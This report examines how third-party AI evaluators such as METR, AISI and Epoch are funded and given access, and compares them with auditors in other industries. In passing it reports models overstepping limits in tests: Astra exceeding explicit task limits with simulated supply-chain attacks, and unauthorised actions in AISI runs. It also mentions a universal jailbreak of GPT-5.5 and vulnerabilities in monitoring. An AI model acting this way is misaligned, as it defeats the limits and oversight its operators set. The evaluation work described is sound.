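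A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that many contributors hadn't known about the funding. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and The Decoder, citing the post, reported that most had believed only Epoch would use their work. Some commenters said contributors might have refused if they had known OpenAI would have the problems.

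Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see all the questions and all but 50 of the solutions, which Epoch withholds. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before announcing the benchmark and received shortly before the o3 launch.

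The contract explains only part of the secrecy. Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them, and not systematically. Even after it could name OpenAI, it didn't immediately explain who owned the problems and who could see them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have "negotiated harder" for the right to be open with contributors.

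OpenAI could have used its access to train models on the test questions, though Besiroglu said the company had agreed verbally not to. Commenters on the post pointed out that the agreement might not stop OpenAI from repeatedly running the test to compare experimental models and keeping whatever raised the score, even without training on the questions.

Epoch was still finishing its safeguard, the set of 50 problems with hidden solutions, when the controversy broke out. Its lead mathematician said he personally believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. OpenAI therefore got the publicity from a record score before Epoch could check it.

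Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly without being asked. It kept working with OpenAI, which commissioned harder problems. Some later support came from other funders, and its published funding list includes $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath.

### Whether dependence changes the results

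OpenAI controlled when Epoch could name its sponsor, and companies removed evidence from METR's reports, but nobody has shown that either evaluator changed a score or reported a conclusion it didn't believe. Some of the restrictions would make sense even for an independent evaluator. For example, a public report shouldn't explain how to evade a company's monitoring.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that evaluators can risk offending developers. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged later,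 including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed with it based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

METR also published two versions of this review. The first assessed Anthropic's report as METR originally received it, and the second took account of planned corrections. METR recommended the first version to readers and explained the differences in an appendix. Other evaluators could easily copy this practice, which lets readers see what changed after the developer responded.

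Anthropic didn't end the relationship. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and had moved staff into Anthropic's offices by October. METR also published an account of new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring on October 22, and OpenAI signed an agreement for further work less than four weeks later. The model's p may be well below 0.2 when an evaluator as prominent as METR publishes this kind of criticism.

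This evidence has two weaknesses. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in May, so its criticism didn't threaten a release. A report that a finished model was too dangerous to sell would test a developer's tolerance much more. The public is also more likely to hear about relationships that last. If a developer quietly stopped inviting a small evaluator, confidentiality terms might prevent the evaluator from explaining why, and it might stay quiet anyway to avoid putting off other developers.

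Brundage and colleagues warn that media backlash after a safety incident could lead developers to hide information and assessors to soften their conclusions. To measure how dependence on developers affects what evaluators report, researchers could compare METR's private reports with the public versions, or check whether evaluators write more harshly about open-weight models, which they can test without permission. Experiments on auditors in other industries offer some indirect evidence.

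### Whether evaluators lend developers legitimacy

Some critics think an honest report can still do harm, because a developer gets credit for letting outsiders in. Gyges writes that METR lacks the independence and staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that presenting it as one looks like an attempt to evade oversight. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that as evaluation on companies' terms becomes normal, people will come to expect independent evaluation to serve developers' needs.

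Mowshowitz is more welcoming, but gives an example of how a developer could get too much credit. He argues that OpenAI's November agreements are valuable but fall well short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised. He thinks Goodfire's part of the programme looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, yet a casual reader might still conclude that OpenAI now had four independent inspectors.

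Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can benefit from alarming results as well as reassuring ones. A finding that a model can scheme or hack also advertises the model's abilities, and the developer can feature it prominently in the system card, so dependence on developers won't always push evaluators towards reassurance. Leicht is more concerned that evaluators rarely recommend for or against a release, which gets the public used to alarming results that change nothing. When an evaluator later finds something dangerous, opponents of regulation can point out that earlier warnings came to nothing.

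Evaluators can reply that they would otherwise know much less. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report reasoned conclusions. That argument suits Anthropic, but access has produced information that outsiders couldn't have obtained. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have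 been more informative.

A critic who refused to work with Anthropic would have had only the public statement. So access is worth having when the evaluator can contradict the developer, as METR did here, and can tell readers what is missing. The critics' case is stronger when a system card names an evaluator without saying what it tested, how long it had or what it was forbidden to say. Leicht's objection applies even to an excellent report, because an evaluator can't make a developer act on it. Evaluators could weaken that objection by stating which results would lead them to advise against a release, although such advice is also the most likely to lead developers to withdraw their access.

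## What other industries show about auditors paid by the firms they audit

Direct evidence on how payment affects AI evaluators is scarce, because their contracts are confidential and few outsiders can repeat their tests. Economists have better evidence from other industries in which firms choose and pay their own assessors, including a randomised experiment in one of them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

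Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules required auditors to hold a certificate from the regulator, which could decertify them for false reports, and barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a plant could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

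Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants had a new system and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

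- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

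The researchers also had readings repeated at some plants under the old system to check the honesty of ordinary audits. Auditors there falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Since about 44% of the repeat readings were over the limit, auditors were hiding roughly two-thirds of the violations. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

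The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they were randomly assigned to than at the others, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. This result is less certain than the one on honesty because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings would nearly halve the estimated reduction. The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the worst plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly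 changed. These plants had the most to lose from honest audits, because the regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for a small violation.

### Payment, choice and checking

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together and had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if only the source of the auditors' pay had changed. They doubt that some of the parts would work alone. An auditor with higher pay and no supervision could simply keep the extra money, and an auditor whom the plant could dismiss would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

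The fourth part, pay for accuracy, started later, so there is some evidence on its effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could explain the rise.

An Italian reform offers a cleaner test of whether it matters who chooses the auditor. Mayors used to choose the professionals who audited their towns' budgets. A law adopted in 2011 replaced this with random assignment, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that changed early with those that changed later. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%, and the share who lived in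 the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. Towns increased their debt repayments by 9% and their net budget surpluses by 8%, mostly by collecting more property tax.

Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the honesty of the audits. The reform also brought in many new auditors, but newcomers can't explain the whole effect, because it remained in larger towns, where the new auditors had to be experienced. Both studies suggest that taking the choice of auditor away from the client matters a great deal.

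Under the permanent reform that Gujarat introduced in 2015, software assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price. Academic auditors recheck the work, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the research. In the experiment, plants paid nothing directly, and neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports a test of whether the permanent version works as well.

The clearest warning for AI from Gujarat is that licensing alone may not make auditors report honestly. The state already certified its auditors and limited how long they could serve a client, yet they still hid most violations. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, several US proposals would have government license private assessors but typically let developers choose and pay them. Licences might work better for AI if the government checked the assessors' work closely, which Gujarat's regulator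 rarely did before the experiment.

### Credit ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

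When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

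Comparing two ratings of the same bond is a good way to rule out changes in the bonds themselves or in the wider economy. The pattern across bonds also makes it likely that fees were the cause. However, this wasn't an experiment, and S&P could have changed its methods in other ways at the same time.

The comparison also can't show that the higher ratings were wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers. Bonsall attributes this to a closer commercial relationship, which encourages issuers to share private information. If so, the earlier ratings may have been too low.

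More recent evidence is also mixed. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Differences between agencies can therefore matter more than who pays them.

The ratings evidence is relevant to AI because developers also hold private information. A developer might show more to an evaluator it has hired and trusts, and the resulting report could be more favourable and better informed. Economists could settle part of the argument about ratings by checking which companies later defaulted. Nobody has a similar record for judgements about catastrophic AI risk, so it would be hard to tell whether a more favourable report was also better informed.

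### Enron and the audit reforms

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and that the consulting put Andersen in a position to audit work it had helped design.

Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and could have survived without Enron's fees, but Brundage and colleagues note that it rewarded staff for keeping clients happy. An evaluation company with many clients could have the same problem if a manager's bonus or promotion depended on one developer.

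In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) conclude from the Enron case that financial dependence undermines oversight, and use it to argue for a pooled fund. Enron illustrates how dependence can undermine oversight, but a single scandal can't show how often this happens, or whether the audit fees did as much damage as the consulting fees.

In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a levy on public companies, which they can't withhold if they dislike an inspection.

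Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. A proposal to make them change auditors periodically failed, despite support from three former heads of the US securities regulator. Brundage and colleagues report that PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking since then. These findings show that oversight hasn't made client-paid audits reliably good, although audits might have been worse without the reforms.

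Both reforms could apply to AI evaluation fairly directly. A limit on consulting would affect companies like Irregular, which also helps developers train their models. An overseer could read an evaluator's transcripts to check how hard the evaluator tried to elicit dangerous abilities, even if nobody knew the correct result. But overseers need agreed standards to judge the work against, and AI evaluation has few.

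### Drug regulators and user fees

In US drug regulation, companies pay for the assessment but can't choose who does it. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies that apply to sell new drugs. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and industry fees cover well over half of the FDA's spending on human drugs. A company owes the fee whatever the FDA decides, and it can't take a rejected drug to a more lenient American regulator.

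The industry does influence the terms. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates targets with the industry, including how quickly the agency will review applications. The fees paid for more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. Faster reviews help patients waiting for a good drug, but they can also put reviewers under pressure.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later than other drugs. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers made corrections, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Difficult applications may also take longer to review and involve riskier drugs, regardless of deadlines. Even if the deadlines did cause harm, the study doesn't show that company money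 was to blame, because Congress could have set the same deadlines for an agency funded by taxes.

The FDA's experience suggests that a public AI evaluator could take developers' money without having to compete for their business. Developers would then have more reason to lobby over how long tests take and what they cover. That could matter a lot for a body like AISI, whose most thorough tests take several weeks.

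### How far the comparisons carry over

The table compares the ordinary arrangement in each industry with frontier AI.

| | Can the assessed firm choose its assessor? | Can it legally refuse an assessment? | What can later show that the assessor was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old audit system | Yes | No | A repeat measurement |
| Credit ratings paid for by issuers | Yes | Usually | A default |
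| Audits of US public companies | Yes | No | Discovery of fraud or errors in the accounts |
| US drug reviews | No | Not if it wants to sell the drug | Harm to patients |
| Outside tests of unreleased AI models | Usually | Usually | An incident or a better test |

Random assignment is less effective when there are few developers. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants. If an AI evaluator were randomly assigned to one of four developers each time, it would have a 58% chance of getting the same developer again within its next three assignments. The evaluator could no longer win the next test by being lenient, but the developer could still reward it with other business or offer its staff jobs.

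AI evaluators also aren't interchangeable. Any competent audit firm could measure the same pollutants, whereas SecureBio specialises in biology and Apollo in deception. If only two groups can do a particular test properly, there is little to randomise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. Longer assignments would probably suit AI developers with complicated internal systems.

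A bigger obstacle is that AI evaluation has no settled measure of accuracy. An engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant by the same method. But two honest AI evaluators can get different results because one used better prompts or a larger token budget, and Brundage and colleagues add that the criteria for passing a test are often unstated. A second test can still show that the first evaluator understated the risk, if it finds a dangerous ability that the first test missed. If it finds nothing, both may have missed something. Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other could therefore reward them for making the same mistake.

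For honest reports to change behaviour, someone also has to act on them. Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. The European Commission can restrict a model, but AISI can't, so a more honest AISI report might not change a developer's behaviour.

None of these studies tested a remedy for auditors' dependence on firms for access. A plant in Gujarat that refused an audit risked closure, so it lost most of its influence over its auditor once it could no longer choose or pay that auditor. An AI developer that could not choose or pay its evaluator could still refuse to provide an unreleased model, unless the law required it to.

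## Which models, developers and risks receive outside testing

Because developers can refuse access, they largely decide which unreleased models outsiders test. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, matches every evaluation in 75 frontier system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, so outsiders ran at most about 166, or roughly two per system card. The same outside organisations appear in different developers' cards.

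Counting tests gives a two-day benchmark the same weight as an investigation lasting several weeks, so outsiders' share of the effort could be much larger or smaller than 32%. The count also omits any test that a developer left out of its system card.

### Recurring funders

The outside evaluations draw repeatedly on a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders. Some overlap would occur by chance. If 20 evaluators each picked one of 50 funders at random, they would have about 17 different funders between them. The ICML paper finds that actual funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. The concentration could be innocent, since few donors are interested in frontier AI evaluation and those who are would naturally support several groups.

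The same donor also helped pay for some of the tests that governments use. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded several benchmarks through a call for proposals, and the British and American institutes included some of them in their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Some developers fund the evaluators that help test their models. The ICML paper covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it probably understates developers' contributions the most. Foundations often publish their grants, whereas developers pay under confidential contracts. Funding is more concentrated than it appears if the undisclosed money comes mainly from a few developers, and less concentrated if it comes from many small donors.

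### Who tested four recent models

The outside tests of four models from 2026 covered a fairly narrow range of dangers.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Cyberattacks and the safeguards against them |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Help with virology |
| Claude Mythos 5 | METR | Automating AI research |
| Claude Mythos 5 | AISI | Cyberattacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Actions outside the scope of a task |
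| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Falsifying data, among other behaviour |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | METR | Automating AI research |

AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) for GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI then said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. AISI couldn't verify the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI and the testers it chose for assurance that the fix worked.

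Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra sometimes went beyond its task in AISI's tests, even when the instructions stated the limits explicitly. Its actions included simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. Six days later, it added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training, and a warning that finding no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

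METR's results are harder to interpret from the summaries in the system cards. In the cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that each model remained well below the ability of the company's researchers and engineers, and added that METR's findings were consistent with this. These statements don't indicate how thorough METR's testing was.

### Differences between developers

Brundage and colleagues reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators and government institutes. Google DeepMind also used outside evaluators but disclosed less about them, while Meta, Mistral and xAI used them less consistently. The difference between American developers has since narrowed, at least formally. Google and Meta took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, and CAISI now has testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

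Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside test of a Chinese model before its release. Chinese law restricts the transfer of some data abroad, American controls restrict dealings with China, and neither country is keen to admit evaluators from a rival. Language is another obstacle. Evaluators are also concentrated in the United States and Britain, where all eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group formed in December 2025 to agree on shared standards, are based. Chinese demand for outside testing may be greater than the lack of known tests suggests, since Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework mentions third-party auditing.

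Many Chinese models have downloadable weights, so outsiders can test them thoroughly after release, but by then the developer can't recall the copies. If AISI finds a flaw in the safeguards of a model that OpenAI hosts, OpenAI can fix it for every user at once, whereas people who have downloaded a model can keep using the old version. Testing before release is therefore more important for open-weight models, but some of the developers that publish weights have been among the least consistent about inviting it. OpenAI's outside review of gpt-oss was an exception.

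Developers' written policies give outsiders little to rely on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The scores measure what the policies promise, and a company may do more or less than that. Many of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, so it would be hard to show that a company had violated its policy.

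### AISI's interrupted access

By September 2025, Anthropic had given AISI access to models at several stages of development, non-public versions and internal security information, and had used AISI's findings to improve its safeguards. A year later, it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it before release, the first time it had left AISI out, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

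Anthropic may have kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing for security reasons. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that only selected American organisations could use the model. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber evaluations after the summer's accidents. In AISI's case, models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and the previous model, Mythos 5, took 17 of them. But AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted that model to American organisations too.

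Later that month, reports said AISI wouldn't receive new models from OpenAI either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On October 12, Britain's AI minister said AISI would keep its pre-release access to both companies' models. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that this followed a hold by the White House.

A White House hold would explain why two rival companies became less cooperative in the same month, which Anthropic's security worries alone would not. If that is what happened, a foreign government interrupted AISI's testing, and AISI's relatively large budget did not prevent it. A legal right of access in Britain might not have helped much either, because the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

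### Days before release and models kept inside

Outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model before release, and often only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. Aviation certification takes months. The EU Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days would be a clear improvement for many evaluators.

A short window also limits how much testing an evaluator can do, even with unlimited money and credits. Finishing 1,000 runs of 100 million tokens each in ten days would mean processing about 116,000 tokens a second around the clock. That would require a very high rate limit, and Brundage and colleagues list "crushingly low" rate limits among evaluators' common complaints.

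Evaluators also lose some of their testing time to technical problems. Some API faults appear only after hours of running. Developers may update the model midway through a test, which invalidates the earlier results, or switch to a weaker version at busy times without telling anyone. If an update arrives on the sixth day of a ten-day test, the evaluator may have to fit the whole test into the remaining four days.

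After a release, developers keep changing the model and the software around it, often without offering outsiders early access to the new version. Nobody knows how long earlier test results remain valid. Evaluators could automatically monitor hosted models for signs of change, but tools for this are at an early stage.

Testing timed around releases misses models that a company uses only internally. A model that speeds up AI research may have its largest effects inside the company, months before customers see it. METR's work on internal models and the new embedded assessments address this problem, but only at a few companies.

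### How deeply outsiders can look

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The examples below include some from later in 2026.

| Access | What the evaluator can examine | Who has had it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers | Any customer |
| Grey-box | Part of how the model works, such as its written reasoning | METR, at four developers |
| White-box | The model's weights and all its internal activity | Anyone, for open-weight models |
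| Outside-the-box | Training details, company documents and special versions of the model | AISI and METR, at Anthropic |

Most evaluators have only black-box access, so the worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on how dangerous the model is. They also have a fraction of the computing, staff and specialised tools of a developer's own teams, so deeper access alone would not put them on equal terms.

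Nobody yet knows how to answer some questions by testing. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now and call for research to make them possible.

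### Social impacts

Developers invite outsiders mainly to test for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and for deception by models. Most capability thresholds cover risks of this kind, and the Frontier Model Forum bases the need for outside assessment partly on those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that most safety policies commit companies to do almost nothing to find previously unknown risks. Developers therefore seldom invite outsiders to test for harms that have no threshold. Company policies only partly cover problems such as emotional dependence on chatbots, and the main California and New York laws on frontier AI do not cover them.

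Other researchers study many of these harms without an invitation. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They scored each source from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand and interpret the result). The study covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

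Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. This gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers found third-party papers by searching for each subject. A paper on bias would naturally include a test for bias, while a developer's report got a zero for every subject it omitted. The scores also measure how fully a source reports a test, not how good the test was. The developers' average apparently includes some reports published after release. Weighting the study's quarterly averages by the number of models gives only 0.56 for reports published at release.

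The scores for individual developers differ a lot.

| Developer | Bias | Environmental costs | Data and moderation labour | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

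Anthropic had the best safety policy in Stelling and colleagues' ranking, but here it scores below DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A developer can evidently be open about catastrophic risks without being open about social ones. The two kinds of risk also mostly have different outside evaluators. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint reports with AISI, METR and Apollo but excluded them because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. The groups with the deepest access to models therefore do little of the work on social impacts.

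The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from about 1.7 for models released in 2022 to 0.2 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. The mix of developers changed, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Since developers used to report these costs, a lack of methods can't be the main reason they stopped. One developer's employee told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies didn't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. The researchers interviewed only ten people, so these comments suggest motives but don't show how common they are.

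Reliable ways of measuring privacy and labour conditions are scarce. Only 8% of the developers' release reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and third parties produced almost nothing on it.

Among public models, the more popular ones tend to receive more outside testing. In one study, American models received the most third-party testing for social impacts, followed by Chinese ones. Models from countries with fewer resources received much less, though the researchers favoured well-known models when choosing which to include.

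### Which gaps more money would close

Lack of money is a plausible explanation for a gap in testing if better-funded evaluators cover the same area. Testing in African languages is a likely example, because using a model in a less common language costs more for the same amount of useful output, and African researchers often lack their own computing resources.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. In the 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across the African projects and the joint tests, groups that designed a test but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access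 it required were at most partly independent.

The form of the funding therefore matters as well as the amount. According to the paper, an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant while it lasts but only partly controls credits from a company.

| Gap | Main cause | Would more money for evaluators help? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in African languages | Funding and control of computing | Yes, especially as cash |
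| Privacy and labour conditions | Missing methods, and missing data on labour | Yes, by paying for research, but slowly |
| Short testing windows | Access | Partly, by paying for more people to work at once |
| Outside cyber tests that Anthropic paused | Security | Partly, by paying for better isolation |
| Environmental costs | Data that developers don't publish | Very little |
| Chinese models before release | Law and politics | Very little |
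| AISI's missing test of Mythos 5.1 | Permission, probably because of the White House hold | No |

Some of these causes overlap, and outsiders can't always tell them apart. A developer that refuses access on security grounds may also want to avoid a delay or an embarrassing result. An evaluator could test the security explanation by offering to work at the developer's offices, using its computers and following its security rules. If the developer still refused, security would be a less convincing reason.

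## Proposals to separate the evaluator from the developer's money

More money would close some of the gaps in outside testing, but it also matters who controls that money. Several proposals would make developers pay for assessment while limiting their influence over the result, and one would use public money instead. The proposals also differ in whether they would give evaluators access to unreleased models.

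### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would require assessors to have good security and a record in red teaming, and it would approve their methods. It would also rotate assessors who had worked with a single company for a set period.

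The suggested contribution is 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie estimated this at $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, roughly what a large listed company pays its financial auditor. Spending plans have grown a lot since then, so the table applies the same rate to the 2026 plans that Fortune reported in October.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% |
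|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $110 million |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | $102.5 million |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | $72.5 million |
| Total | $740 billion | $370 million |

The total is an upper bound because it includes spending on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. But even if only a quarter of the spending counted, the fund would receive $92.5 million a year, more than AISI's planned annual budget of about $80 million.

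A fund with the full $370 million might struggle to spend it well at first. It could pay more than 1,200 specialists $300,000 each, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people on this work. Much of the early money would have to go to training people, building tests and buying computing power.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the levy, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from larger companies, which record the capital spending. Two of the most important developers could therefore pay little, while Amazon and Microsoft pay the levy on data centres that others use. A levy on all spending on AI development, including computing rental and salaries, would be fairer.

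The closest precedent is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which started in October 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, managed it at first. The fund shows that rival developers will pool money and let an outsider manage it. However, it makes research grants, so it has never had to send an assessor to test a company's unreleased model, and it started with less than 3% of $370 million.

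Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Forum could start the new fund by expanding the existing one. That would be quick, but the Forum's members are the companies being assessed, and they could write weak rules before an independent nonprofit took over.

The bigger weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. But a voluntary fund's most severe sanction is probably expulsion, and an expelled company would no longer have to contribute. A compulsory levy, like the one that pays for oversight of American financial auditors, would secure the fund's income, but the law would also have to give assessors a right of access.

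A pooled fund also wouldn't remove every financial tie. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who used to work at AI companies may still own shares in them, and that others may hope to get jobs there. Charnock and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to disclose such conflicts and wait before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. A fund could make both a condition of payment, though a waiting period would make it harder to recruit evaluators.

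### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before the U.S. Congress, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require outside assessment but let developers hire their own assessors. The bill, whose lead sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, sets different duties for two sizes of company.

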